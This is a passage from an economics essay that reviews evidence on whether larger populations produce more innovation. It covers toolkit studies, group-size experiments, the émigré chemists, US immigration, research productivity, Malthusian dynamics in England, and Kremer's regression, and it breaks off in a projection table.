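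Hunter-gatherers do not follow the same pattern. Collard, Buchanan and colleagues (2013), in *Risk, mobility or population size?*, studied groups in western North America around the time of European contact. Their results, as summarized in *Tool use as adaptation*, favor environmental risk as the explanation. Where failing to find food is more dangerous, people make more specialized tools, whatever their numbers. Read (2012), in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, cites Inuit groups of only a few hundred people with very complex tools, and disputes that the Oceania data support Henrich's model.

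Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population alongside at least one rival explanation. Two supported an effect of population. Of the six that did not, four found a link only with environmental risk. Vaesen and colleagues argue that even the two favorable studies may have detected an effect of specialization, since larger societies have more people who spend their lives practicing one craft. This is a good objection to Henrich's account of copying but a weak one to the population–ideas loop, since Kuznets expected larger populations to invent more partly because they allow more specialization.

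Henrich and colleagues call the count misleading because, they say, several of the six negative studies use the same or very similar data, and one contains no statistical test. More importantly, they reply that the theory concerns the number of people who share information, which may be far larger than the number in a census. A band of 300 that regularly meets its neighbors can learn from thousands of people. Counting each band separately would then hide even a strong effect of population. Kline and Boyd had made the same complaint about earlier studies on continents, where nobody had measured contact. They recorded whether contact was high or low for each island in their own study, according to RDocumentation's description of the data.

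The reply makes sense, and Kremer's theory requires it, since he counts everyone who can eventually learn from everyone else. But it makes the theory harder to test. A small group with complex tools isn't a counterexample if it might have had many contacts, so researchers have to measure contact before they look at the tools. Until they do, the negative results on continents are weak evidence against the theory, and they don't support it either.

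In a mathematical model from *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, the number of tools a population can maintain grows with the square of its size, or with the fourth power for tools that combine earlier ones. Contact could therefore matter a great deal, since two equal groups that merge can maintain four times as many of the simpler tools as either could alone. But the model assumes that larger populations lose tools less often, so it is not evidence that they do.

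### Group-size experiments

In a laboratory, researchers can choose how many people learn from one another. In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues put 366 male students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. Each student watched a video on making an arrowhead or a fishing net, then tried to draw the tool in a computer game over 15 rounds. The net was harder to make but earned more. Between rounds, students could see how well others in their group had done and copy their methods.

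Larger groups improved their designs more often, Science News reported in *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures*. Small groups were more likely to lose the ability to make the net and settle for the arrowhead. Henrich and colleagues take this as support for Henrich's account of Tasmania. Andersson and Read (2014) reanalyzed the same data in *Group size and cultural complexity* and concluded that the larger groups had done worse.

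Other experiments varied how many people each participant could learn from. In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi (2014) gave people jigsaw puzzles and showed them either one or three half-finished puzzles from the previous "generation". The average number of pieces solved rose over time when people saw three puzzles, but not when they saw one. Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues compared learning from one person with learning from five, on tasks that included tying complex knots. The groups with five teachers made markedly more progress, according to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*.

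*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports the opposite result for paper planes. Planes flew farther over successive generations when each participant learned from one earlier plane, but not when each had two or four to learn from. Participants who saw more designs may have been unable to keep them all in mind. So larger groups help in some tasks but not in others, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to imitate thousands of years of invention.

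Too much contact can also hold back invention. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) had people and computer-controlled learners build virtual tools. Large populations with only partial contact between their members produced the most complex tools. When everyone can copy the same successful design, they may stop exploring alternatives that would have led to better ones later. Kremer's model leaves out this effect, so in it more contact always means faster growth.

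## Do more inventors and larger markets produce more innovation today?

In a modern economy, a larger population can raise innovation by supplying more people who might have useful ideas, which is the channel in Kremer's equations, or more customers. Developing an invention costs the same however many people use it, so sales in a large market can cover the cost of a project that would lose money in a small one. The numbers of inventors and customers usually increase together, but they might not with AI labor, which could do research without buying anything.

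Comparing countries is a poor test of either channel, because ideas cross borders and companies sell abroad. Inventive places also attract people. Migrants prefer places with good prospects, so immigration and patents would rise together even if immigrants had no effect on invention (Terry, Chaney and colleagues, 2026, *Immigration, Innovation, and Growth*). Economists therefore look for events that moved people, or changed the number of buyers, for reasons unrelated to innovation.

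### Émigré chemists and Soviet mathematicians

In April 1933, the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. Of the 535 chemists at German and Austrian universities, 93 had lost their posts by 1941, and 26 of those went on to work in the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, used the émigrés' arrival to test whether new researchers lead other people to invent more.

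Moser and her colleagues studied the 166 classes of US patents in which German and Austrian academic chemists patented between 1920 and 1970. The émigrés had patented in 60 of these classes. The other 106, in which only other German or Austrian chemists had patented, served as the comparison. The researchers counted patents by American inventors in each class, leaving out the émigrés' own. The average rose from 149 patents a year before 1933 to 287 afterwards in the émigré classes, but only from 218 to 249 in the comparison classes. After adjusting for the age of each class, foreign patenting and agreements among companies to pool their patents, they attribute 75 extra patents per class per year to the émigrés, an increase of 31%.

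The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway, and their patent classes were about four years younger than the others. Moser and her colleagues therefore also made an estimate based on the classes in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they had no reason to choose a field for its prospects in America. This raised the estimated increase to 71%. The higher figure fits historical accounts in which antisemitism kept émigrés out of the most promising American fields, but it applies only to classes that émigrés entered because dismissed chemists had already worked in them.

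There are two reasons to doubt the size of these effects. First, many of the yearly effects are no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for each class's trend before 1933. Second, an extra 75 patents a year in each of 60 classes makes about 4,500 a year, counting a patent once for every class it belongs to, which is hard to credit to 26 professors. Moser and colleagues suggest that the professors were part of a wider movement, and they identify 34 junior German chemists who also went to the United States. The evidence that the émigrés increased American invention is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage.

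The extra patents came from new entrants rather than established inventors. Each year, 58 more people per class began patenting in émigré classes, and about three-quarters of them had no earlier patents in any of the 166 classes. The 47 people who patented jointly with an émigré had 8 patents in these classes before 1933 and 568 afterwards. Among 210,410 Americans who had patented in the 166 classes before 1933, those with more of their work in émigré classes became slightly less likely to patent afterwards.

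Moser and colleagues conclude that the émigrés increased invention overall instead of shifting it from one field to another. Their evidence supports this well within chemistry, where they found no unusual movement of inventors between the two groups of classes after 1933. But some of the entrants might otherwise have invented in other industries, and the study does not measure any such loss.

The arrival of Soviet mathematicians after the Soviet Union collapsed seems to have had a different effect. George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2012), whose work Moser and colleagues describe, compared American mathematicians in fields where Soviet émigrés were active with those in other fields. The Americans facing more competition published less, especially in top journals, and some moved to other fields.

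The two studies agree that incumbents did not benefit, but Borjas and Doran concentrated on incumbents, while Moser and colleagues also counted the people who entered the field later. Theorems are nonrival even though space in top journals is limited, so an American who lost that space to a newcomer may still have proved the theorem. A fixed number of university posts would be a more serious obstacle, because if each newcomer takes a post from someone else, the gain in ideas is only the difference between what the two would have discovered. For a larger population to produce many more ideas, the number of people who can afford to do research has to grow with it.

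### Immigration and patents in US counties

Earlier studies of US immigration disagreed about whether educated immigrants encourage natives to patent more. According to Moser and colleagues, comparisons of states suggested that they do, while comparisons of cities showed no significant effect. Immigrants may choose a county for reasons that also make it inventive, and Terry and colleagues improved on the earlier work by separating out those reasons.

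Migrants tend to settle near people from their own country, and Terry and colleagues use this tendency to predict immigration to each county. But past migrants also chose where to live, so a county with a large community from some country may have been prosperous for a century. The researchers therefore predict where each nationality would have settled. For each period since 1880, they multiply the number of people arriving from a country by the share of migrants from other countries who went to a given county. Repeating this over about a century gives a predicted map of ancestry in 1975. They combine this map with later arrivals from each country to predict each county's immigration in every five-year period. A county that attracted people from everywhere in 1900 might still have had lasting advantages, so they measure changes in patenting rather than its level and often allow each county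 its own trend.

An additional 10,000 immigrants in a county led patents per 100,000 residents to rise by 1.22 more from one five-year period to the next. Terry and colleagues describe this as 25% of the average increase, which is about 4.6 patents. The effect is about 4% of the average county's total of about 31 patents per 100,000 residents. Wages also rose by about $150 a year in 2010 dollars, and counties within 100 kilometers benefited too.

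Immigrants' effect on patents was five times as large when they had 3.7 more years of schooling than average. Kremer's simplest equation gives everyone the same chance of inventing something, so this result is a clear sign that the equation is at best an approximation for modern economies. Kuznets more carefully assumed that additional people would be as well educated as the existing population.

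About 80% of the extra patents came from domestic inventors. Immigrants may have helped them by sharing ideas, taking on other work, or buying their inventions. The study is good evidence that additional people can raise innovation, but it does not separate the effect of more inventors from that of more buyers.

Terry and colleagues also fit a growth model to these results. They estimate that doubling the number of researchers in a place raises its research output by about 74%, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.8. This is a local counterpart of λ, the exponent on the number of researchers. In the model, US patents and income per person would be about 5% lower without the increase in immigration after 1965. An earlier version by the same team, Burchardi, Chaney and colleagues (2020), gave 8% for innovation and 5% for wages. This modest difference shows that the national figures depend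 on the model as well as the county data.

### People who never become inventors

Many people who could invent something never do. *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) linked patent records to tax records for 1.2 million US inventors. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median income. A gap remained among children with similar mathematics scores early in school, so early ability does not explain the whole difference.

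Exposure to invention seems to explain part of the rest. Children who moved to an inventive area at a young age were more likely to become inventors, and they tended to invent in the fields common there. Girls were more likely to invent in a field if they grew up near women who did, but not if they grew up near men who did. Role models and personal contacts are more likely explanations for such specific patterns than better schools or richer parents.

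A society can therefore have more inventors without having more people, but the share of people who invent cannot exceed 100%. *After the Spike*, a book about falling populations by the economists Geruso and Spears, compares a world of one billion people, half of whom are innovators, with a world of ten billion, a tenth of whom are. The smaller world has half as many innovators. Because so few people invent anything now, spreading opportunity could offset slower population growth for a long time, but not forever.

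### Larger markets

Drug development is a convenient field for studying how market size affects innovation. People of different ages need different medicines, and the number of people reaching each age depends mostly on births decades earlier. When the large baby-boom generation entered middle age, companies could expect to sell more drugs for middle-aged patients, regardless of what was happening in science. In 2004, Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn used such demographic changes to measure the effect of market size. According to Geruso and Spears, a 1% larger market led to about 4% more new drugs.

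This is strong evidence that companies invent what people will buy, but we can't apply the 4% to the economy as a whole. If it held there, doubling every market would produce sixteen times as many new drugs. Part of the response was probably a change in what companies worked on. Chemists hired to develop a heart drug may have stopped working on an asthma drug, and this comparison would count the gain in heart drugs as an effect of the larger market without subtracting the loss in asthma drugs. A growing world population would enlarge most markets at once, so companies would have fewer researchers to draw from shrinking ones.

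After the Second World War, about 8 million ethnic Germans expelled from Eastern Europe settled in West Germany, increasing its population by almost a fifth. *Market Size and Spatial Growth* (Peters 2022) compares counties that received many expellees with counties that received few. Bombing had destroyed much of the housing in cities, so the authorities sent many expellees to rural areas rather than to the places with the best economic prospects. The counties that received more expellees had lasting gains in population, manufacturing employment and income per person.

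Those gains fit the idea that larger markets encourage firms to enter and improve their products. But the expellees were also workers, and some may have started businesses or brought skills the county lacked, so the result does not isolate the effect of demand. Peters's growth model implies that the expellees' arrival raised West German income per person by about 12% after 25 years. Like the 5% in the US immigration study, this national figure comes from a model fitted to local differences.

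The two channels depend on each other. A larger market can make research profitable, but companies still need people who can do it. If the supply of researchers barely grows, higher demand will mostly raise their pay or draw them away from other projects. Additional researchers also need someone to fund work that may take years to produce anything useful.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The studies of migration and markets estimate how invention responds to additional people at a particular time. They do not measure φ, which describes how much harder the next improvement is to find after a century of improvements. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues 2017, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020) addressed this by comparing growth with the effort that produced it.

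"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines research productivity as the percentage growth in technology divided by the number of researchers. For the whole US economy, it measures technology by total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labor and capital do not explain. It estimates the "effective" number of researchers by dividing spending on research and other intellectual products, such as software and books, by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. The result is roughly how many such people the money could have hired.

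Between the 1930s and the early twenty-first century, the effective number of researchers rose by a factor of 23 while growth slowed somewhat. Research productivity thus fell by a factor of 41, halving every 13 years on average. To keep the growth rate constant, the country would have needed to double its research effort every 13 years.

Research productivity has fallen sharply for the economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues note that it should have stayed stable if people were keeping growth going by inventing new kinds of products as existing ones became harder to improve, the way electric motors followed steam engines. They also found declines for individual products. Computer chips have doubled in density about every two years since the early 1970s, but by 2014 each doubling needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell for most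 measures of crop yields.

To estimate φ from these declines, they assume that λ equals 1 and divide the annual fall in research productivity by the annual growth in technology, which gives 1 − φ. Chip density grew by 35% a year while research productivity fell by about 7%, so 1 − φ is 7/35, or 0.2, and φ is 0.8. The table shows the same conversion for their other estimates. Each crop has two because they used two measures of research.

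| Field | Change in research productivity per year | Implied φ |
|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | −2.4 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.8 |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% | −6.2 or −3.5 |
| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | −7.3% or −4.4% | −5.3 or −2.8 |
| Wheat, 1969–2009 | −6.1% or −3.3% | −5.8 or −2.7 |
| Cotton, 1969–2009 | −3.4% or +1.3% | −1.5 or 1.9 |

Chips are among the best cases by the estimate of φ, even though their research productivity fell among the fastest. Each 1% improvement in chips made the next one only slightly harder, but there were so many improvements that the added difficulty accumulated quickly. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies kept hiring researchers because almost every industry could use better chips.

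The estimate of −2.4 for the whole economy is a little lower than the −2.1 that Roodman reports. If −2.4 is right, doubling the number of researchers once, without changing its later growth rate, eventually makes the level of technology about 23% higher than it would otherwise have been, so more researchers still improve technology, but with strongly diminishing returns.

The estimate also depends on λ. If researchers duplicate some of each other's work, crowding at a given time explains part of the fall in productivity, and ideas have not become as hard to find as the table suggests. With λ at 0.8, the local exponent from the immigration study, the same US figures give a φ of about −1.8, and with λ at 0.5, φ would be about −1. These higher values of φ do not make acceleration more likely, because duplication also reduces what each additional researcher contributes. In Kremer's model with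 a land share of one-third, acceleration requires (1 − φ)/λ to be below 3, but the ratio is 3.4 with λ at 1, about 3.6 at 0.8, and about 4 at 0.5. With a land share of 10%, the ratio only has to be below 10, so all three values of λ would still allow acceleration.

### What the research-productivity figures leave out

Calling ideas "harder" to find means judging an idea by the percentage improvement it produces. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions that benchmark, and Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. The choice of benchmark matters greatly for chips. Their density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so a one percent improvement added about 3 million times as many transistors in 2014 as in 1971. Even with 18 times as many researchers, each one added well over 100,000 times as many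 transistors in 2014 as a researcher did in 1971.

The choice of benchmark matters less for the whole economy. Technology grew by about 1.5% a year, roughly tripling over the period, so the absolute improvement per researcher fell by a factor of more than ten, compared with 41 for the percentage improvement. The choice does not affect whether the loop accelerates, as long as the units are consistent, because φ already accounts for the difference between percentage and absolute gains.

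Output per researcher can also fall without ideas becoming harder to find. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* compares this to a car that slows down, which might be on a rougher road or have a failing engine. The blogger behind Nintil points out that including Intel greatly lowers measured research productivity in the chip industry, so a large company may have become worse at research while ideas were no harder to find. Bloom and colleagues do not rely on the extreme estimate that includes Intel, but they accept that established firms may increasingly do "defensive" research to protect their positions, which would raise spending without adding much to growth.

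How much reform can help depends on why research productivity has fallen. Reform could raise productivity without adding people if research institutions have become less efficient. If the easy discoveries are gone, reform can bring a one-time gain, but each later improvement will still be harder than the last. According to an article in Asterisk, the finding that each researcher now produces much less helped inspire movements to make research institutions more efficient, though the article disputes that ideas themselves are getting harder to find.

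Measuring a single country adds another problem, because US growth uses foreign discoveries but the US total leaves out the researchers who made them. Productivity growth can also change without any new invention when companies move workers to better uses. Bloom and colleagues expect that reasonable corrections for these problems would not change the basic result. That seems likely given how large the decline is, but the corrections could move φ across the dividing line, since the US estimate is close to it when land's share is one-third.

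Firm-level evidence is a useful check because it does not depend on national accounts. Bloom and colleagues compared research spending at publicly traded US companies with growth in their sales, market value, employment and sales per worker. Research productivity fell at more than 85% of the companies, by around 10% a year on average. But a company can grow by taking customers from a competitor, which does not add to economic growth. The firm data also imply values of φ between −0.8 and 0.1, much higher than the value for the whole economy. They strengthen the case that research productivity is falling, but do not show how quickly improvements get harder to find.

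*Draft for comment* accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that this alone does not imply stagnation. Growth can continue as long as research effort keeps rising quickly enough.

### From local gains to a world total

Migration moves people between places, whereas the population–ideas loop depends on adding people to the world. Part of a local gain from migration may therefore be a loss elsewhere. Moser and colleagues cite evidence that German university departments that dismissed scientists suffered large and lasting declines in research. The world's net gain in patents was smaller than the United States' gain. Today's migrants might also have invented something at home, though probably less if they had worse schools, less funding or fewer colleagues there.

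Local studies can also miss gains, because they estimate the effect of newcomers by comparing places and so leave out any benefit the places share. If immigrants in one county help invent a better medicine that the whole country uses, patents rise there, but the county does not become healthier than the others as a result. Geruso and Spears mention the Japanese researchers whose work on LEDs made efficient white light possible everywhere. A study comparing Japanese cities would miss nearly all the benefit. Leaving out shared benefits makes local estimates too low as a guide to the world total, whereas displacement makes them too high, and nobody has measured which error is larger.

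Even a perfect estimate for a county might not apply to a world of eight billion people. Kuruc (2024), in *Population Growth, Ideas and the Speed of History*, suggests that λ may change with population, because collaboration matters less and duplication matters more as population grows. He considers it unclear which effect dominates at today's population. The local estimate of 0.8 is therefore compatible with a world λ above 1 or well below 0.8.

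Kuruc also asks what a larger population does for the people in it. If λ equals 1 and a constant share of people do research at constant efficiency, the level of technology depends only on the total number of years people have lived. Suppose a discovery takes 100 billion person-years. A population of 5 billion makes it in 20 years and a population of 10 billion in 10, but in both cases people live 100 billion person-years without it. A larger population makes the discovery sooner, as the theory of accelerating growth requires. This does not mean that more of the people who ever live will have better technology, unless the larger population also changes how many people live after the discovery.

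## Did better technology turn into more people?

The loop also requires that better technology lead to a larger population, which Kremer assumed. There is fairly good evidence that better technology led to denser populations in premodern societies, but estimates of how quickly this happened differ by a factor of ten, and populations also grew for reasons unrelated to invention.

### From a better plow to a larger village

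*Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) describes the link with a small model of family decisions. Each adult spends a fixed share of income on raising children, so richer adults have more of them. For simplicity, each child has a single parent. Suppose the share is one-fifth and a child costs 100 bushels of grain to raise. An adult with an income of 500 bushels then raises one child, and the population stays constant.

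Now a better plow raises income to 550 bushels. Each adult raises 1.1 children, so the next generation is 10% larger but has no more land. If land's share of output is one-third, the extra workers bring income down to about 533 bushels. At that income each adult still raises more than one child, so the population keeps growing, and income falls to about 522 in the generation after. Eventually income returns to 500, and the village has a third more people than before.

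Income returns to 500 because that is the cost of a child divided by the share of income spent on children, and a better plow changes neither. If people chose to spend only a sixth of their income on children, income would settle at 600. In *The Malthus delusion*, Persson objects that Malthusian theory compares people to plants and animals, although people make decisions about fertility. The objection does not apply to Ashraf and Galor's model, because parents in the model do make such decisions. Historical records are needed to test whether real families behaved this way.

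Malthus thought low income restrained population in two ways. Under the "preventive check", people marry later or never, and so have fewer children. Under the "positive check", more people die of hunger and disease. A better harvest weakens both checks.

### Density and income in 1500

As with the Pacific toolkits, simply comparing technology and population would not show which caused the other. Ashraf and Galor therefore look at how long ago the people of each country took up farming. Early farmers had a head start in writing, metalworking and transport, and a country's population in 1500 CE cannot have influenced when farming began thousands of years earlier. They separately estimate how productive each country's land is from its soil, temperature and share of arable land.

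Countries that had farmed for longer or had more productive land were more densely populated in 1500, but not clearly richer. Among the 31 countries with income figures, a 1% longer history of farming went with 1.34% higher population density but only 0.16% higher income per person. For land that was 1% more productive, the figures were 0.58% and 0.04%. Neither effect on income was statistically significant. The density results also hold in a larger sample of 147 countries, and the pattern is similar for the years 1 and 1000.

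Some lasting advantage might have caused both early farming and dense settlement. To allow for this, Ashraf and Galor predict the start of farming from the number of domesticable wild plant and animal species in each region. This raises the estimated effect on population density in 1500 to 2.08%. They could not repeat this check for income because too few countries have data.

The evidence on income is much weaker than the evidence on density. With only 31 countries, the margin of error around the 0.16% estimate runs from a slight fall to a rise of about 0.4%. The income figures come from the economic historian Angus Maddison. If he filled gaps by assuming that premodern incomes were similar, using his figures to show that they were similar would be circular. Maddison indicated that he had not done so. Ashraf and Galor gave less weight to countries with identical figures, which hardly changed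 the estimate for 1500. When they gave more weight to populous countries, the estimate rose to 0.28%, still not statistically significant. But reweighting cannot correct any figures that were guesses.

The population figures, from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, are also disputed, especially for sub-Saharan Africa and Mesoamerica. But only very large errors that were related to the history of farming could produce such a strong pattern in density.

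### Births, deaths and wages in England

England's records go back far enough to show whether births and deaths responded to income. On the estates of the Bishops of Winchester, heirs paid a fine to take over a dead tenant's land. Kelly and Ó Gráda (2010), in *Living Standards and Mortality since the Middle Ages*, used 12,378 of these payments to count deaths in the decades before the Black Death, the plague that reached England in 1348. After a poor harvest, deaths rose immediately among tenants and about a year later among nobles. Since nobles had enough to eat, Kelly and Ó Gráda suggest that hungry people travelled in search of work or charity and spread epidemics to everyone else.

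For the period after 1540, Kelly and Ó Gráda used registers from 404 parishes. The effect of wages on deaths had largely disappeared by the late 1600s, even though real wages had fallen by about a third over the preceding century. It returned for a time in the early 1700s. They attribute the weakening partly to poor relief, which parishes across the country funded with local taxes from the 1620s. London organized its relief later, and the effect lasted about a century longer there. The timing fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. If they are right, a government can weaken the positive check without making people richer.

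Tenants also paid a fine when a daughter married. In *The Preventive Check in Medieval and Pre-industrial England*, Kelly and Ó Gráda (2011) found that a 10% rise in the price of wheat reduced the number of small fines, which poorer families paid, by about 5% within two years. The number of large fines rose by about 4%, probably because richer families could buy land from neighbors in debt and settle their children on it. A national average would hide much of this difference between poorer and richer families.

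National totals had suggested that births and deaths responded only weakly to wages. In *From Malthus to Solow*, Crafts and Mills (2009) found no effect of wages on deaths, and an effect on births that ended in the mid-1600s. They revised this considerably in *The Race between Population and Technology* (2020), mainly by counting effects that build up over several years. Between 1570 and 1760, a 10% rise in earnings raised the birth rate by about 8% and lowered the death rate by about 4%. Together, these effects added roughly a third of a percentage point to annual population growth. After 1760, the effect on births was about 5%, and the effect on deaths was no longer statistically significant.

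Crafts and Mills also estimate that the population could grow by 0.4% a year before 1760 and 1.5% a year afterwards without pushing wages down, though with wide margins of error. Two counties illustrate the difference industry made. Between 1770 and 1840, Lancashire's population rose by about 370% and its real wages by 23%. Agricultural Dorset's population grew by only 80%, but its real wages fell by 25%.

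English incomes rose alongside population even before industrialization, rather than simply returning to a fixed level. Real annual earnings rose by 0.45% a year after 1660, while the population grew from 5.3 million to 7.2 million by 1780. Daily wages stagnated over the same period, so the higher earnings seem to have come largely from working more days. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) also finds that population growth held wages down only weakly, so incomes could depart from the Malthusian level for long periods.

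### How quickly did income return?

In *Speed of Convergence in a Malthusian World*, Deseau (2023) derives a formula for how fast income returns to its old level, which multiplies land's share of output by the combined response to income of marriage, births within marriage and survival. He sets land's share at one-half and uses the middle of the published estimates for England, in which a 1% rise in income increases births by 0.21%, including the effect of more marriages, and survival by 0.1%. The speed is 0.5 × 0.31, or about 15.5% per 25-year generation, so half of any gain remains after 112 years. Higher and lower estimates of the responses give half-lives of 64 and 230 years.

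The Black Death is a natural test case because it killed people but left the land intact. Deseau simulates a plague that kills 60% of the population. With land's share at one-half, income per person rises by 58% and then takes centuries to come down. This path resembles English data on output per person, but Deseau first removed the slow-moving trend from the data, which may have removed part of the slow return he was looking for.

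Incomes may also have stayed high after the plague because the level to which they return had risen. Voigtländer and Voth argue in *Malthusian Dynamism* that this happened in Europe. In their account, the Black Death led to later marriage, which reduced births, and to lastingly high death rates and incomes. It is hard to tell from wages alone whether income was returning slowly to its old level or had moved quickly to a new one.

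Other economists think the return was fast. VoxEU's *Taking Malthus seriously* summarizes a study by Jakob Madsen, Peter Robertson and Longfeng Ye of 17 European countries between 900 and 1870. They believe wages stayed roughly constant, and argue that wages would have drifted if half-lives were centuries long. Deseau lists their half-lives as 29 years for income, 12 for population and 11 for wages. His own estimates for a range of countries cluster around 120 years, and he points out that Madsen, Robertson and Ye filled gaps in their data by interpolation.

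The shortest half-lives are hard to believe if changes in births caused much of the return, since a baby takes longer than 12 years to become an adult worker. Random errors in old data also make the return look faster than it was, because a figure that is too high by mistake is usually followed by a lower one. But 112 years may be too long for England, since combining Crafts and Mills's responses for 1570 to 1760 with a land share of one-half gives about 37 years.

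### What a slow response does to the loop

As in the fuller version of Kremer's model, a slow response leaves income above m, the level at which population is constant. If technology improves at a steady rate and the response is proportional to the logarithm of income, the gap settles at

ln(income / m) = technology's growth rate × half-life / 0.693

The table applies this formula with land's share at one-half, so that population grows twice as fast as technology.

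| Technology growth per year | Population growth per year | Income above m, 29-year half-life | Income above m, 112-year half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.04% | 1% | 3% |
| 0.2% | 0.4% | 9% | 38% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 23% | 124% |

The first row shows the average population growth rate over the twelve thousand years before 1700. At that rate, even a slow response keeps income within a few percent of m, which is close enough for Kremer's simple model. In every row, population eventually grows as fast with the slow response as with the fast one, but people are richer with the slow response.

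The later doublings in the earlier worked example took 100 years and then 50. A population response with a half-life of 112 years would be too slow to keep up with them, so income would rise further and further above m. In rich countries the response eventually reversed, and higher income went with fewer children.

Population growth also lowers wages long before it improves technology much. Crafts and Mills suggest that one extra percentage point of population growth plausibly adds only 0.05 percentage points to productivity growth. The loop could therefore operate over thousands of years without helping a generation that had too many people to feed.

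### Population growth without invention

Kremer uses population as a measure of technology, so every doubling of population counts as a 26% improvement in technology if land's share is one-third. But farmers who move into an equally fertile empty valley can double their numbers with the plows and seeds they already have. The area under cultivation could grow even though the world's land area was fixed. A long run of good weather can also support more people without any invention. Disease can kill people without any loss of knowledge, yet a plague that killed 60% of the population would count in Kremer's equation as the loss of a quarter of all technology.

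The online essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* concludes that Kremer's model probably overstates innovation's role in premodern growth. It bases this on what its author calls "some shallow reading" about the history of agriculture, so it is more useful for describing the problem than for judging its size. Ashraf and Galor's results leave the same problem open, because their measure of technology includes soil and climate as well as knowledge. A dense population on good land may therefore owe nothing to invention. Ashraf and Galor also note, following Jared Diamond, that some regions proved better for farming than the places where it began, once crops and animals had reached them.

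The spread of a single technique can even make population growth accelerate. Suppose 100,000 farmers live among 3.9 million foragers, and the number of farmers grows by 0.1% a year while the number of foragers stays constant. The total population grows by 0.0025% a year at first. After about 3,700 years the two groups are equally large and the total grows by 0.05% a year, twenty times as fast, although nobody has invented anything since. This kind of acceleration ends when the fast-growing group makes up nearly everyone or runs out of land, and it takes another invention to start it again.

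Population growth in England after 1770 came from a rise in births of almost 6 per 1,000, mostly because people married earlier, and a fall in deaths of about 6 per 1,000, as epidemics came under control. Crafts and Mills doubt that higher incomes were the main cause of either change. Federico and Tena (2023) find that, in the world as a whole, modern population growth began before the medical progress and economic growth that are supposed to have caused it. Ideas did contribute in England, where vaccination helped to eliminate most deaths from smallpox. But vaccination lowered m by letting more people survive at a given income, and this would appear in Kremer's equation as an improvement in production.

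One reply is that spreading a technique also takes ideas. A commenter on the essay describes technological progress as people learning from others and then improving what they inherited. Farmers who take wheat to a colder valley have to find out when to sow it and which seeds survive the frost. More farmers can try more varieties, so such adaptation fits the feedback loop well.

The reply is weaker for a crop that grows in a new region just as it did in the old one. Its spread depends more on migration and contact than on the number of potential inventors, and stops once the crop has reached all the land that suits it. The reply does not cover climate or most changes in disease. Population is therefore a poor measure of technology over a few centuries, but a better one over several thousand years, when good and bad weather roughly cancel out and useful crops have had time to spread. The objection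 is less of a problem for Kremer's claim that larger populations invent more, because the additional people could have ideas whatever made the population grow.

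## Does the long-run record show steady acceleration?

If the whole loop operated for most of history, population should have grown faster as it got larger. Growth was clearly much faster in recent centuries than in ancient times. The dispute is whether the growth rate rose gradually all along, as the loop predicts, or stayed low for thousands of years and then jumped.

### Von Foerster's curve and Kremer's regression

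The curve that von Foerster and his colleagues published in 1960 predicted world population well for thirty years. With B set to 1, 3.02 billion people in 1960 and an infinite population on 13 November 2026, their equation gives 4.3 billion people for 1980 and 5.5 billion for 1990. Kremer's table gives 4.45 and 5.33 billion. But constant growth of 2% a year from 1960 would also have given 5.5 billion for 1990, so the curve's success is weak evidence of acceleration. The equation then gives 12 billion for 2010 and 29 billion for 2020, but the actual population will be a little over 8 billion on 13 November 2026.

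Kremer tested the idea by dividing the time from 1 million BCE to 1990 into 37 intervals and using a regression to fit a straight line that predicts the average population growth rate in each interval from the population at its start. Growth rises by 0.524 percentage points a year for each additional billion people, with a standard error of 0.026. If technology had improved at a rate unrelated to population, this slope should have been zero. The line passes almost exactly through zero growth at zero population, as his simple model predicts, and it accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates (R² = 0.92).

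The slope hardly changes when Kremer starts in 200 BCE (0.537) or gives longer intervals more weight (0.504). It is 0.522 with Edward Deevey's population estimates, 0.497 with Colin Clark's and 0.816 with John Durand's, though Durand's cover only five intervals. The relation is also positive within Europe, China and India. When Kremer estimates B instead of setting it to 1, he gets values between 0.91 and 1.43.

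Random errors in the population figures cannot easily explain Kremer's finding that population grew faster when it was larger. If an estimate for one date is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, so such errors make low populations appear to go with high growth.

The R² of 0.92 depends largely on the modern intervals, however, because growth never exceeded 0.45% a year in any interval that began before 1800 but reached 2% in the 1960s. When longer intervals get more weight, R² falls to 0.62. Without that weighting, the relation is statistically significant in samples that end between 4000 BCE and the second century CE, but not in those that end during the following centuries. It becomes significant again around 1000, loses significance with the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, and regains it after 1500, except during the wars of the early 1600s. With the weighting, it is significant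 in every sample that ends after 4000 BCE.

### Running the fitted law forward

A harder test of Kremer's law is to use it to project population forward from different starting dates. The law sets annual growth at 0.524% per billion people, so the projected population reaches infinity after 1/(0.00524 × P) years, where P is the starting population in billions. If the law had held exactly, every starting date would give the same year for reaching infinity.

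| Starting year | Population (millions) | Year of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | about 37,700 |
| 3000 BCE | 14 | about 10,600 |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | about 2800 |
| 200 BCE | 150 | about 1070 |
| 1 CE | 170 | about 1120 |
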